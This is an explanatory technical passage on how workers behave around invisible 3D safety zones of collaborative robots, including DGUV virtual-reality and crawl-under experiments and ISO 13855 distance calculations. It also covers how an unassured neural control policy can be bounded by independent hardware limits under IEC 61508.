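The accident insurers studied how people behave around an invisible protective zone. DGUV's *Protective devices employing 3D safety zones on machines* describes the experiment, which ended in 2012. Each of the twenty participants fitted parts into a real frame on a real turntable, taking turns with a virtual robot that could not hit them. They each completed 20 work cycles with a box-shaped zone and 20 with a spherical one. The zone had either no marking, tape on the floor or an outer warning field. A tracking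 system followed each person's head and hands.

People entered the box-shaped zone far more often than the spherical one, especially at its edges when there was no tape on the floor. The sphere was smaller and had no corners jutting into people's natural path. People's highest walking speed in each cycle averaged slightly less than the standard 1.6 m/s, which supports using that figure, although some individual movements may have been faster.

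The results on marking are less clear. DGUV's 2026 guidance reports fewer intrusions with the warning field and treats this as a sign that the field works. But according to the original project page, people differed so much that the researchers couldn't establish whether the tape or the warning field was better. People moved fastest with tape on the floor, perhaps because it made them feel safer.

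A pilot study with two people shows how much the shape of a zone might affect the number of demands. *Gestaltungsanforderungen an dreidimensionale Schutzräume für Fertigungszellen mit Mensch-Roboter-Interaktion* (Hoyer, Hauke and colleagues, 2012) reports an average of 28 intrusions per half-hour run with a box-shaped zone and 2.5 with a spherical one. The robot's task was the same in both cases, but two people are far too few to give a reliable ratio. Neither person felt in danger or noticed any real disadvantage from stopping the robot. The stops would probably be more annoying in a factory with production targets.

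The insurers' institute tested bypassing in a physical experiment, separate from the virtual-reality study, in which people tried to crawl under an invisible zone without triggering it. Such zones can't reach the floor, because measurement errors would make the sensor report the floor as an obstacle. Of 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or older, 41 crawled through a 300 mm gap. At 250 mm, 30 of 41 succeeded, but at 200 mm only one did. Results for ten adults were similar. The 2025 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, now limits the gap to 200 mm for zones that detect only whole bodies, and allows 300 mm only if a risk assessment justifies it.

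The same guidance includes a calculation of how far the edge of a zone should be from the hazard. With a reaction and stopping time of 0.3 s, the distance is 973 mm for a sensor that reliably detects objects 55 mm wide. A sensor that needs objects to be 70 mm wide may miss an outstretched arm, so the distance rises to 1,450 mm. The 0.20 m allowance in the example hall would therefore be too small for a detector that recognises a worker's trunk but not their arms.

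In other virtual-reality experiments, DGUV found that unpredictable robot paths, higher speeds and shorter distances had unfavourable effects on people. An end-to-end policy can move the arm along a different path each time, so workers may find it harder to learn where they can stand without stopping it. A zone shaped to fit a fixed workspace, with a warning field around it, would help, but the workspace has to stay small, which limits the tasks the policy can do.

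### When the policy needs no assurance of its own

Under the parent standard IEC 61508, a control system that places demands on a safety system doesn't have to count as safety-related if it meets four conditions. The automation company Omron summarises this rule in *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To*. The right-hand column applies the conditions to the policy.

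| Condition | Example hall |
|---|---|
| Allow for more than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures of the control system per hour | Assume up to 25 approaches an hour |
| Demonstrate that the actual rate stays within the assumed one | Count approaches outside the policy and halt work at the limit |
| Determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes | Assume any movement possible within fixed limits on load, speed and workspace |
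| Keep the control system separate and independent from all safety-related systems | Use a separate computer and give the policy no control over camera settings or the release of a stop |

The second condition requires somebody to show that the policy doesn't cause more demands than the safety function can handle. Testing can't show this for every future version of the policy, but an independent counter can enforce the limit. For the third condition, engineers can't list every way a neural network can go wrong, but they can assume that the policy will make the worst movement the limits allow.

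These generous assumptions make the detector harder to assure. At 25 approaches an hour instead of ten, PL b requires a miss rate below 4 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 7.5 million test approaches without a miss, compared with three million before.

The policy can therefore go unassured only if hardware or assured software outside it limits its effects on the load, the number of approaches, the cameras' view and the detector's reaction time. Those limits probably also provide the "behaviour control" that ISO/IEC require for level D in addition to separation. If a manufacturer relies on the policy having learned to carry boxes low enough for the cameras to see over them, that learned behaviour is part of the safety case, and every update has to preserve it.
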